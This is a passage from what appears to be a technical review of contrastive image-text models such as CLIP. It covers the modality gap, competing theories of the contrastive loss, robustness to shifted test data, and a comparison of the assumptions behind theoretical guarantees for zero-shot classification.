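The offset in the two-photo example may explain these results. Removing an offset and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 stretches the differences between scores, as a lower temperature would. For offsets of +0.41 and −0.41, which give CLIP's gap of 0.82, the stretch is about 20%. Stretching hurts a model that makes mistakes at a low temperature, because it makes the model more confident in them. It helps a model that makes no mistakes or whose temperature is too high. The barrier may therefore show that the embeddings suit their temperature, not that images and texts repel each other.

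Training from scratch gives more direct evidence. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang and colleagues trained one model from an ordinary random start, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For another model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. *Mind the Gap* was right that the start matters, but a gap also forms when there is almost no gap to begin with. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* reports that the gap widened during the first ten steps in all 100 random starts of CLIP it tested.

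Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference between images and text as well. They trained two encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits and gave both the same starting weights. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was around 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance. A gap can therefore arise without different kinds of data or different starting weights, but it seems to require a low temperature. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already found a gap after removing the suspected causes in an idealised setting, and proposed calling it a contrastive gap.

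### Does the loss close the gap or open it?

Two recent theories disagree about whether the contrastive loss closes the modality gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, argue that it tends to. They prove that if nothing restricts the embeddings and every image has one exact text match, the loss is lowest when matching embeddings coincide and the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. They also find that the gap closes when the image embeddings and the text embeddings must each stay in a cone of fixed width.

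Yi and colleagues argue that the gap persists because of dimension collapse, meaning that embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than they have entries. If images lie in one hyperplane and texts in another, the angle between their centres shrinks only to the smallest angle between the hyperplanes. CLIP's embeddings of MSCOCO do show this collapse, and Yi and colleagues estimate that images and texts share 212 dimensions.

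This explanation is incomplete because the theorem takes the smallest angle as given, which leaves open why training cannot turn the hyperplanes until they coincide. The proof for cones also considers only the pair exactly at the two centres, and the pull can vanish for other pairs. If all embeddings make the same angle with their centre, as in the two-photo example, moving the captions' cone to the opposite side changes every score by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged.

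Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, find a force in the loss that pushes images and texts apart. Let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_t$ be the densities of the image and text embeddings on the sphere, and let $H$ be differential entropy. For large batches and low temperatures, the loss is approximately, up to a constant,

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(t)]-\tfrac12\big[H(\rho_x)+H(\rho_t)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_x\,\|\,\rho_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\rho_x)\big].$$

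The first two parts are alignment and uniformity. The third arises because CLIP contrasts an image only with captions, never with other images, so moving an image embedding to where there are few captions lowers the loss. The divergences have a minus sign, so the loss falls as the two densities become more different. When both views share one encoder, as in SimCLR, the densities are equal and the third part is zero. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) likewise attributes the gap to the repulsive part of the loss rather than to the starting weights.

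But alignment pulls the other way, and in the two-photo example the two forces cancel exactly. Cai and colleagues analyse the push while holding the alignment of each location fixed, but moving real embeddings changes both the push and the alignment. Their result shows that the loss contains a separating force, but it doesn't show that there is a gap at the loss's minimum.

Part of the disagreement comes from different data. Yi and colleagues give each image one exact partner. Cai and colleagues let one caption suit many images, and accept that the two densities can coincide when the pairs are fully compatible. The two groups still disagree about what happens with imperfect pairs, where Yi and colleagues blame restricted embeddings and Cai and colleagues blame the loss.

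### Changing the captions and the negatives

Cai and colleagues tested their account in a simulation where both views show the same hidden angle, but the second adds random error to it. More error led to a larger difference between the two distributions of embeddings. This is weak evidence, because the error spreads out the second view's data before any encoding, so encoders that just copied their inputs would also show a growing difference.

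In a more informative experiment on photographs, they fine-tuned the last layer and the temperature of two OpenCLIP models on MSCOCO, replacing a share of the captions with captions of other photos that contained an object of the same category. With no replacements, the ResNet-50 model had a gap of 0.845 and ranked the right item first in 39.8% of searches, averaged over both directions. With every caption replaced, the gap rose to 1.081 and the success rate fell to 22.6%. The other model, a ViT-B/16, changed in the same way. Worse pairs therefore widen the gap, but the mismatch account of Liang and colleagues also predicts this, so the experiment cannot show which theory is right.

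Mager and colleagues instead swapped image and text embeddings at some positions in the batch, so that some negative pairs consisted of two images or two texts. An offset then no longer cancels, because two images share it but an image and its caption do not. The table shows the results of fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 on MSCOCO.

| Fine-tuning method | Distance between centres | Correct caption ranked first | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
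|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1% of positions exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of positions exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Exchanging 1% of the positions removed most of the gap and left retrieval unchanged. This would be expected if the size of the gap has little effect on the ordinary loss, because a small penalty would then be enough to close it. The starting temperatures also differed slightly (0.02 with exchanges, 0.01 without). Raising the temperature closed the gap completely but ruined zero-shot classification, so a small gap does not show that a model is good.

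### Whether the gap matters for accuracy

The size of the gap is a poor predictor of how well a model performs. Cai and colleagues compared nine pretrained models. The best at retrieval found the right caption for 74.1% of images and had a gap of 0.85. A ResNet-50 also had a gap of 0.85 but found the right caption for only 48.0% of images. The model with the smallest gap, 0.60, found it for 67.0%.

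Shifting the embeddings of a trained model also has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on five tasks by 0.1 to 2.4 points, but they had to widen the gap for some tasks and narrow it for others. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) also finds inconsistent effects from moving the text embeddings. The scoring rule explains why gap size and accuracy have no simple relation. Adding the same vector to every prompt's embedding adds the same amount to every class's score for a given image, so it can change the predicted class only because the embeddings are then rescaled to length 1. Adding a vector to the image embeddings favours some classes over others, whether or not those classes are correct.

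Yi and colleagues predict that projecting image and text embeddings onto their shared dimensions will align all pairs perfectly. On ImageNet, the projection reduced the angle between the centres of the two sets of embeddings from 71.0° to 50.4°, but it did not align the pairs perfectly. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.5%. Simply shifting the embeddings to a similar angle lowered it further, to 60.4%. Yi and colleagues say the prediction fails because it assumes that two images are exactly as similar as their two captions, which is not true in CLIP.

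For tasks that use only images, *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found no harmful misalignment and considers separate regions for images and text reasonable. The distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings is a crude measure of their separation. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that how easily a classifier can separate them also depends on their shapes.

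### Agreement between separately trained models

If the density ratio determines the scores, the scores of models trained separately on similar data should agree. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) tested for a stronger form of agreement, in which an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) turns one model's embeddings into another's. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP trained on LAION-400M, with SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss, and with FLAVA, another image-text model.

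They fitted the map on photos of cats and dogs from the Oxford Pets dataset. It raised the cosine similarity between two models' embeddings of the same photo from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. It also brought the models' text embeddings into much closer agreement, although it was fitted only on images. Photos from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the map, and a map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. More flexible maps matched the images better but worked less well on text.

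A short argument shows why equal scores lead to one map for both. Suppose two models with $d$-entry embeddings satisfy $f(x)\cdot g(t)=\tilde f(x)\cdot\tilde g(t)$ for every image and text. Put the two models' embeddings of $d$ texts into the columns of matrices $G$ and $\tilde G$. Then $\tilde G^{\top}\tilde f(x)=G^{\top}f(x)$, and if $\tilde G$ is invertible,

$$\tilde f(x)=A\,f(x),\qquad A=(\tilde G^{\top})^{-1}G^{\top}.$$

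The map between the image embeddings is therefore a linear map $A$. All embeddings have length 1, so if the images are varied enough, $A$ cannot stretch or shrink any direction and must be orthogonal. The scores stay equal only if the same $A$ also maps the text embeddings.

Real models have different gaps, so Gupta and colleagues subtract each model's average embedding before fitting, separately for images and texts. The text correction uses some text data, but it mainly affects the cosines and makes little difference to classification.

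The prediction that models trained on different datasets give equal scores rests on an assumption about how the datasets were made. Gupta and colleagues suppose that both datasets come from one underlying distribution of pairs, and that each dataset's builders kept a pair with probability $u(x)\,v(t)$, where $u$ depends only on the image and $v$ only on the text. If the average of $v$ over the texts paired with an image is the same for every image, and the average of $u$ over the images paired with a text is the same for every text, the filtering changes the density ratio only by a constant factor. Keeping only English captions meets this condition if every photo is equally likely to have one. LAION-400M does not meet the assumption, because its builders used OpenAI's CLIP to keep pairs whose image and text matched. That filter also makes the model trained on LAION less independent of OpenAI's.

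Such a map is not evidence that the models have recovered hidden factors. If both models had recovered the same factors up to a rotation, as in the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, a rotation would connect them. But the argument from equal scores does not depend on factors, so two models trained on captions that name only the camera would also agree up to a rotation, as would two models that had learned the same wrong labels. The result does show more regularity than block identifiability guarantees, which would allow two models to differ by any invertible function of the shared factors. Testing recovery would require comparing the embeddings with factors known in advance, as in the experiments on rendered scenes.

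### Robustness and the training data

CLIP's accuracy drops less than that of earlier models on shifted tests, whose photos differ from ordinary ones. On the new photos of ImageNetV2, most models trained on ImageNet lost 12 percentage points, while CLIP lost 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, its diversity, training with language, prompts, and the contrastive loss. It measured how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test exceeds that of ImageNet-trained models with equal ImageNet accuracy.

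To isolate the effect of language supervision, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" collected the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. It trained a CLIP model on the photos with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same photos with their labels. The two models were about equally robust to distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

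Fang and colleagues then used 15 million Flickr photos, which do make CLIP more robust when it is trained on them. They trained SimCLR on the photos alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Prompts and other contrastive losses did not explain the robustness either, and earlier work had ruled out training set size alone. They concluded that the diversity of the training images is the main cause, and that language helps mostly by making such images easy to collect.

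This is hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' mechanisms, in which detailed captions make a model rely less on backgrounds. By their account, the model trained on Flickr text should have been more robust than the classifier. However, that model's accuracy was only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

A diverse collection might help simply because it contains near copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model's accuracy was up to 69% on sketches that had a duplicate in its training data and 35% on sketches that had no similar image there.

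They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the shifted tests fell only slightly. Close matches therefore help with individual images but do not explain most of CLIP's robustness. The remaining data may still contain sketches of other things, from which a model could learn to recognize a drawn dog. This would be a form of the feature sharing that Xue and colleagues describe, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test for it.

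In the 2025 comparison of CLIP and DINO, captions brought no extra robustness on ImageNetV2, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' findings. A model that is robust to new photos may still be sensitive to wording. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* shows that CLIP can change its answer for a photo when only the prompt template changes.

### Different origins for the same pairs

Because CLIP's encoders can fit essentially any distribution of pairs, as Stuart and Wolf proved, a low loss shows that a model matches that distribution, but not how the pairs arose. The table for two photos and two captions, in which one pair in five is mismatched, could have at least three origins:

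| How the pairs arise | Chance that the photo shows the hidden animal |
|---|---|
| Someone photographs an animal and gets the caption wrong 20% of the time | 100% |
| Someone illustrates a given word and picks the wrong animal 20% of the time | 80% |
| Someone has an animal in mind, and the photo and the caption each get it wrong 11.3% of the time, independently | 88.7% |

All three produce the same joint probabilities, so the optimal scores, the lowest loss and the gap are the same. In each case the photo and the caption are independent given the hidden animal. But a perfectly trained encoder recovers that animal from the photo with certainty only in the first case. Mehta and Harchaoui's condition, that the photo adds no information about the label once the caption is known, holds only in the second.

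Information from outside the pairs, such as a record of which animal stood in front of the camera, would help to tell these cases apart, but more pairs or a better fit would not. Changing one step of the process would also help. For example, if photographers wrote captions more carefully, mismatches would become rarer in the first case but not in the second, where the captions are already right and the errors come from the pictures.

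## The assumptions side by side, and why the results are hard to compare

The same image-text pairs can arise in several ways, so proving anything about CLIP requires choosing a model of the data first. The table compares ten such choices.

| Result | What image and caption share | Discrete or continuous | Independence assumed | Encoders | Loss analysed | Quantity guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
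| Stuart and Wolf | Unspecified | Continuous | None, but the density ratio must exist and mutual information must be finite | Able to approximate any continuous function | Divergence from the true joint distribution | Some encoders come as close as desired to the joint distribution |
| Li and colleagues | Unspecified | Either | None | Any score, bounded for finite data | Contrastive loss against all negatives | How often a true caption outranks a random one |
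| Zhang and colleagues | A class, apart from labelling errors | Discrete | None | Any, with $k$ entries | Spectral loss | Linear-probe error |
| Chen and colleagues | One of $K$ topics | Discrete | Image and caption, given the topic | Any class with a score that separates topics | Contrastive loss, finite batches | Zero-shot error |
| Mehta and Harchaoui | Unspecified | Either | Image and label, given the caption; violations enter the bound | Kernel methods | Squared error | Squared gap to the best image classifier |
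| Oko and colleagues | Unspecified; one root in the tree model | Either; discrete in the tree model | Image and label, given the caption, exactly | Any bounded score; transformers in the tree model | Contrastive loss | Divergence between true and predicted class probabilities |
| Daunhawer and colleagues | Identical content, and style that can change | Continuous | Private factors from everything else | Smooth, one entry per content factor | Alignment and entropy ($J$) | Content, up to an invertible function |
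| Liu and colleagues | Coupled factors that differ slightly | Continuous | Private factors from everything else | Embeddings of length 1, as many entries as factors | Contrastive loss, unlimited negatives | Factors, up to a rotation or reflection |
| Ren and Li | Features of unequal strength | Discrete | Features from each other, noise from everything | Linear | Contrastive loss, gradient descent | Balance between features |
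| Huang and colleagues | One of two classes | Discrete | Image noise from caption noise | One layer of ReLU neurons | Contrastive loss, gradient descent | Linear-probe error |

Only three of the ten results concern zero-shot classification: those of Chen and colleagues, Mehta and Harchaoui, and Oko and colleagues. Of these three groups, only Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the required loss, and their proof is for a linear image encoder.

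### Road signs under different skies

Chen and colleagues illustrate their problem with a photo of a stop sign. The caption mentions the sign but not the blue sky and white clouds in the photo. Extending this example shows how the theories differ.

Suppose there are ten equally common types of sign, and the sky is equally likely to be blue or grey, whatever the sign. The sign and the colour of the sky are easy to see in every photo. Every caption names the sign, and one in 100 also names the colour of the sky, always correctly. The two tasks are to classify the sign and to classify the colour of the sky.

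| Theory | Sign type | Sky, if captions never mention it | Sky, if one caption in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal density-ratio score | Correct | Scores ignore it | Correct, with suitable prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear probe succeeds | Bound uninformative | Bound uninformative |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct, if the margin is large enough | Scores nearly ignore it | Assumptions fail |
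| Mehta and Harchaoui | Captions lose nothing | Chance | Correct, with 50.5% confidence |
| Oko and colleagues | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Daunhawer and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Excluded, because it is discrete | Dropped | Not covered |
| Early growth under gradient descent | Learned quickly | Not reinforced | Learned slowly |

The density ratio gives the most favourable result for classifying the sky. For an image of a stop sign under a blue sky, the ratio is 10 for "a stop sign", 20 for "a stop sign under a blue sky" and 0 for "a stop sign under a grey sky". An optimal model can therefore classify the sky by picking the highest-scoring of the 20 prompts that name both a sign and a sky. But a model that ignores the sky has a loss only 0.01 × log 2, or 0.007 nats, above the minimum. The prompt "a blue sky" never occurs as a caption, so the loss does not determine its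 score.

With the spectral loss, the answer depends on embedding size. In the co-occurrence matrix, the patterns that separate signs have a singular value of 1, and those that separate skies have a singular value of 0.1. Embeddings with 10 entries keep only the signs. With 20 entries, they also keep the sky, and a linear probe can read it. Zhang and colleagues' bound does not capture this because 99% of captions fit both skies equally well, which puts the labelling error at 0.495.

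In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the sign can serve as the topic only if captions never mention the sky. Otherwise the image and caption still depend on each other once the sign is known. Treating each combination of sign and sky as a topic restores independence but violates the completeness condition. Two pairs that differ only in the sky both have the caption "a stop sign" 98% of the time, and no score can rank a photo's own caption above an identical one.

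Even if no caption mentions the sky, the image encoder can store information about it in a direction orthogonal to every caption embedding. This doesn't change any of the scores, so it doesn't affect the loss. A linear probe could then identify the sky, even though prompting with any of the captions could not.

In Mehta and Harchaoui's theory, the residual dependence is 0 for the sign and 0.99 for the sky. The indirect predictor gives the correct sky a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. It still classifies every photo correctly, but a small estimation error could reverse the answer. Oko and colleagues require the residual dependence to be zero, so their guarantee covers only the sign. Even for the sign, captions must occasionally be wrong, because they assume that every image has some chance of occurring with every text.

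The identifiability proofs exclude the sign because it is discrete. They also do not cover a sky that one caption in 100 mentions. Some captions depend on the sky, so it is not private, but most captions do not reveal its value.

Under gradient descent, some features take longer to learn than others. Suppose each sign and each sky has its own 0-or-1 entry in the data, and the step size is 1. By the early growth rule, the coefficients that separate signs grow by 10% per step, and those that separate skies grow by 0.5%. After 50 steps, the sign coefficients are 117 times their starting size, and the sky coefficients are 1.3 times theirs.

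Huang and colleagues' comparison also depends on the task. Captions give a strong signal about the sign, which favours image-text training, but almost none about the sky. The theorem therefore does not apply to the sky, and the growth rates favour image-only training there if the alterations preserve the sky's colour.

### Exact copies have no density ratio

No data can satisfy both Daunhawer and colleagues' assumptions and Stuart and Wolf's. Daunhawer and colleagues assume that content is continuous and has exactly the same value in the image and the caption. Stuart and Wolf assume that the joint distribution has a density relative to independent pairing, and that mutual information is finite.

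Suppose an image and its caption share a single factor, such as the sign's height in the picture, that is uniform between 0 and 1. On a plot of the image's value against the caption's, true pairs always lie on the diagonal, while independently drawn pairs have probability 0 of lying exactly on it. A density ratio would have to multiply this probability of 0 to get 1, which no function can do.

If the image and caption both reveal a continuous factor exactly, their mutual information is infinite. Rounding the factor to $K$ equally likely values makes the information $\log K$, which is 2.3 nats for ten values and 13.8 for a million, and keeps growing as the rounding becomes finer. If the image and caption instead both reveal one of $K$ equally likely topics, the information is exactly $\log K$, and the density ratio also exists.

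With exact continuous content and unrestricted scores, the population loss therefore has no minimum. CLIP's length-1 embeddings and minimum temperature keep the loss finite, but the log density ratio does not exist here, so the best score under those limits cannot equal it.

Mutual information also cannot explain why an encoder should keep all the content, because it is already infinite when two embeddings share one continuous factor exactly. Daunhawer and colleagues consider their results consistent with the view that contrastive training maximises mutual information, but their proof relies on the entropy terms in $J$ instead.

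Adding a little noise removes the conflict. If the caption's value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the mutual information is about 3.2 nats, and each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds about 2.3 nats. Liu and colleagues let caption factors vary around image factors, so their model has a density ratio, unlike the model of Daunhawer and colleagues.

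Real captions fit the density-ratio account better because words are discrete. A caption with frequency $p(t)$ cannot have a density ratio above $1/p(t)$, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the captions, which is finite for texts of limited length. Stuart and Wolf formally assume that both inputs are continuous vectors, but this looks easier to relax than the assumption of exact continuous content.

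### Content does not explain all the dependence

The model of Chen and colleagues also conflicts with that of Daunhawer and colleagues if we treat content in the second as the topic in the first. Chen and colleagues require image and caption to be independent given the topic. Daunhawer and colleagues model the caption's style as an altered copy of the image's style, so image and caption can remain dependent once the content is known.

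Suppose captions always name both the sign and the sky, but name the wrong sky a quarter of the time. If we ignore the requirement that factors be continuous, the sign is content and the sky is style. When the sign is a stop sign, a caption that mentions a blue sky raises the probability that the photo shows a blue sky from 50% to 75%. Given the sign, the image and caption still share 0.13 nats of information. This dependence disappears only if the altered style keeps no trace of the original. It never disappears in the simulations of Daunhawer and colleagues, because they alter style by adding noise to the old value.

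Adding style to the topic makes image and caption conditionally independent again, but it changes what the theory implies about the sky. If wrong captions are rare enough for completeness to hold with a small failure probability, Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that the scores depend on the sky. By contrast, Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem implies that optimal embeddings drop it. Both can be correct, because the theorems concern different losses and only Daunhawer and colleagues limit the embedding to one entry per content factor. A continuous style would also require infinitely many topics, which Chen and colleagues do not allow.

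### The same model under different error measures

A model that classifies every sign correctly but ignores the sky has very different errors under different measures. In the original example, where one caption in 100 names the sky, the model's loss is 0.007 nats above the minimum. Li and colleagues measure the probability that a true caption outranks a random one, which is 0.9500 for this model instead of the best possible 0.9505. Its zero-shot accuracy on the sky is 50% instead of 100%.

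The bounds cannot be converted into each other either. For this excess loss, Li and colleagues' bound allows the ranking probability to fall by up to 0.12, but the actual drop is 0.0005. Oko and colleagues' bound, with unlimited prompts, allows up to 17 percentage points of extra error on the sign, but there is none. Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem gives no error rate for this model because it covers only encoders that reach the exact minimum of $J$.

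### Negatives, batches and sample size

With ten equally common types of sign, a CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs contains about 3,277 photos of each type. Training therefore treats thousands of suitable captions as wrong matches for every photo. Chen and colleagues include these photo-caption pairs in their analysis, Huang and colleagues exclude them, and Li and colleagues cover both cases.

The choice of negatives can change whether the loss has a minimum. With random negatives, the density ratio for "a stop sign" and a photo of one is 10, so the best score is finite. If the negatives never pair a photo of a stop sign with a correct caption, raising the scores of correct pairs always lowers the loss, so no finite score is optimal.

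Li and colleagues also leave the true caption out of the denominator of the loss, whereas CLIP includes it. They argue that including it is not a good feature of InfoNCE, but that the effect can be negligible when there are many negatives.

Stuart and Wolf, Daunhawer and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all work in the limit of infinitely many negatives. To connect InfoNCE with $J$, Daunhawer and colleagues also fix the temperature at 1 and score pairs by squared distance. Chen and colleagues keep the batch size finite, but their error bound is uninformative at CLIP's batch size.

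Chen and colleagues have a separate theorem on how many batches are enough for the training loss to be within $\varepsilon$ of the population loss for every score the network can produce. It requires at least

$$\frac{8M\log N}{\tau\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2\mathcal{N}}{\delta}$$

batches of $N$ pairs, where $M$ is the largest possible score, $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of distinct scoring functions. With $M=1$, CLIP's batch size, its minimum temperature, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 2.5 million batches even for a network with only one scoring function. CLIP's 400 million pairs make about 12,200 batches. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the calculation shows only that the theorem does not apply to CLIP's training set, not that CLIP had too little data.

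### Conditions that are hard to check on web data

Chen and colleagues assume that a limited number of topics explains all the dependence between images and captions. This has a testable consequence: with $K$ topics, the table of density ratios has rank at most $K$. But nearly every web photo occurs only once, so nobody can estimate the table by counting pairs. Filling it in with a trained CLIP model would mean relying on the model that the theory is supposed to explain.

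Residual dependence is hard to measure for a similar reason. Estimating it directly for one caption requires many labelled photos with that exact caption. Mehta and Harchaoui could compute it in a simulation because they chose the distributions. They also assume that a given image would get the same captions in the benchmark as on the web, which is hard to check because most benchmark photos have no captions.

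Checking the assumptions behind the identifiability proofs would require knowing the number of content factors and whether the unknown generators are invertible. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may not be fully verifiable in practice", and rely on simulations and on tests of pretrained models. Simulations show which assumptions can be violated while the result still holds. Better accuracy on real photos is weaker evidence, because it can have other causes, such as rescaling the embeddings.

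### How researchers judge each other's assumptions

*A survey of multi-modal learning theory* (Huang and Huang, 2023) reviews the field, but the journal accepted it in April 2023, before most of the results in the table appeared. Later comparisons come mostly from papers that also propose their own theory.

These papers differ on which results belong together. Mehta and Harchaoui knew of only one earlier theory of zero-shot prediction with self-supervised training, by Chen and colleagues, and of concurrent work by Oko and colleagues. Stuart and Wolf list five studies of zero-shot transfer in CLIP, but one is the experiment on near-duplicate images by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and another, by Li and colleagues, presents a theory of retrieval.

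Mehta and Harchaoui's objection to coarse labels still applies to Chen and colleagues' theory, because finer topics violate completeness in the road-sign example.

Liu and colleagues argue against a single causal direction by citing MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where text guides the image, and CelebA, a set of face photos where the image guides the text. They are right that web data mix such cases, but this is less of a problem than it appears for Daunhawer and colleagues, who describe the caption's factors as altered copies of the image's for convenience and point out that both could be altered copies of a common original. Liu and colleagues' model assumes the same degree of variation for all pairs, so a mixture of careful and careless captions would violate that assumption even without a causal direction.

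Li and colleagues object that many earlier bounds show only that a low contrastive loss implies a low classification loss. They instead bound the gap from the best possible performance, but for retrieval on pairs from the training distribution. They therefore don't have to link captions to labels, which is the hard part of explaining zero-shot classification.

Stuart and Wolf argue that earlier theories assume the encoders can represent the relationship they are meant to learn. This is clearest in the work of Chen and colleagues, who assume that a good score exists. Stuart and Wolf's own theorem can justify such an assumption only where a density ratio exists, so it cannot justify one for exact continuous content.

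### Attempts at a common framework

We can at least rank several of the theories by how much they require of the density ratio. Oko and colleagues are the strictest, requiring the ratio to lie between two positive bounds. Mehta and Harchaoui's estimation results require its average over true pairs to be finite. Stuart and Wolf require only its average logarithm to be finite. In the road-sign example, the average ratio is 10.1 and the average logarithm is 2.31, so the data meet the two weaker requirements. They fail the strictest one because some pairs never occur.

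Stuart and Wolf's density-estimation framework, which builds on that of Baptista and colleagues, covers CLIP, image-only training, and the model of Liu and colleagues. But it includes no labels or prompts, so we cannot use it to tell whether a low loss helps with a task.

The matrix factorisation of Zhang and colleagues also covers image-text and image-only training and explicitly accounts for embedding size, but it is exact only for the spectral loss.

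Mehta and Harchaoui instead offer a framework for the task that splits the error into parts due to estimation, captions and prompts. They also show that a weighted inner product of embeddings can approximate the density ratio, which connects their theory with matrix factorisation. Combining density estimation with this split of the error seems the most promising route, although it would still leave out exact continuous content and the order in which the model learns features.

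Liu and colleagues propose to unify alignment and uniformity with the preservation of information. Their argument requires image and text embeddings to have the same distribution at the optimum. But the two distributions differ at some optima of the two-photo example, and trained CLIP models have a modality gap, so the argument is a weaker basis for a general theory.

### Checks for a new theorem

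- Replace every caption with the name of the camera. If the proof still works, the theorem is about the loss and needs a further assumption before it can explain object recognition.
- Apply the theorem to the sky as well as the sign. At least one condition should fail or one error term should grow when captions rarely mention what the task requires.
- Write down which two variables are independent, and given what. Then test the claim on a vague caption, a wrong caption and a caption that mentions an unusual detail.
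- Check whether any continuous quantity is identical in image and caption. If so, results that use the density ratio or finite mutual information do not apply.
- Look for labels hidden in the choice of negatives. CLIP does not know which captions in a batch also suit the image.
- Calculate how much the loss rises if the encoder ignores the feature in question. If the theorem tolerates a larger excess loss, it does not guarantee that the encoder learns the feature.
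- Insert CLIP's values: a temperature of 0.01, a batch of 32,768 and 400 million pairs. Include unspecified constants in the estimate, since setting them to 1 can make a useless bound look informative.
- Find out who chooses the embedding size. A proof that nuisance factors disappear may depend on leaving no room for them.
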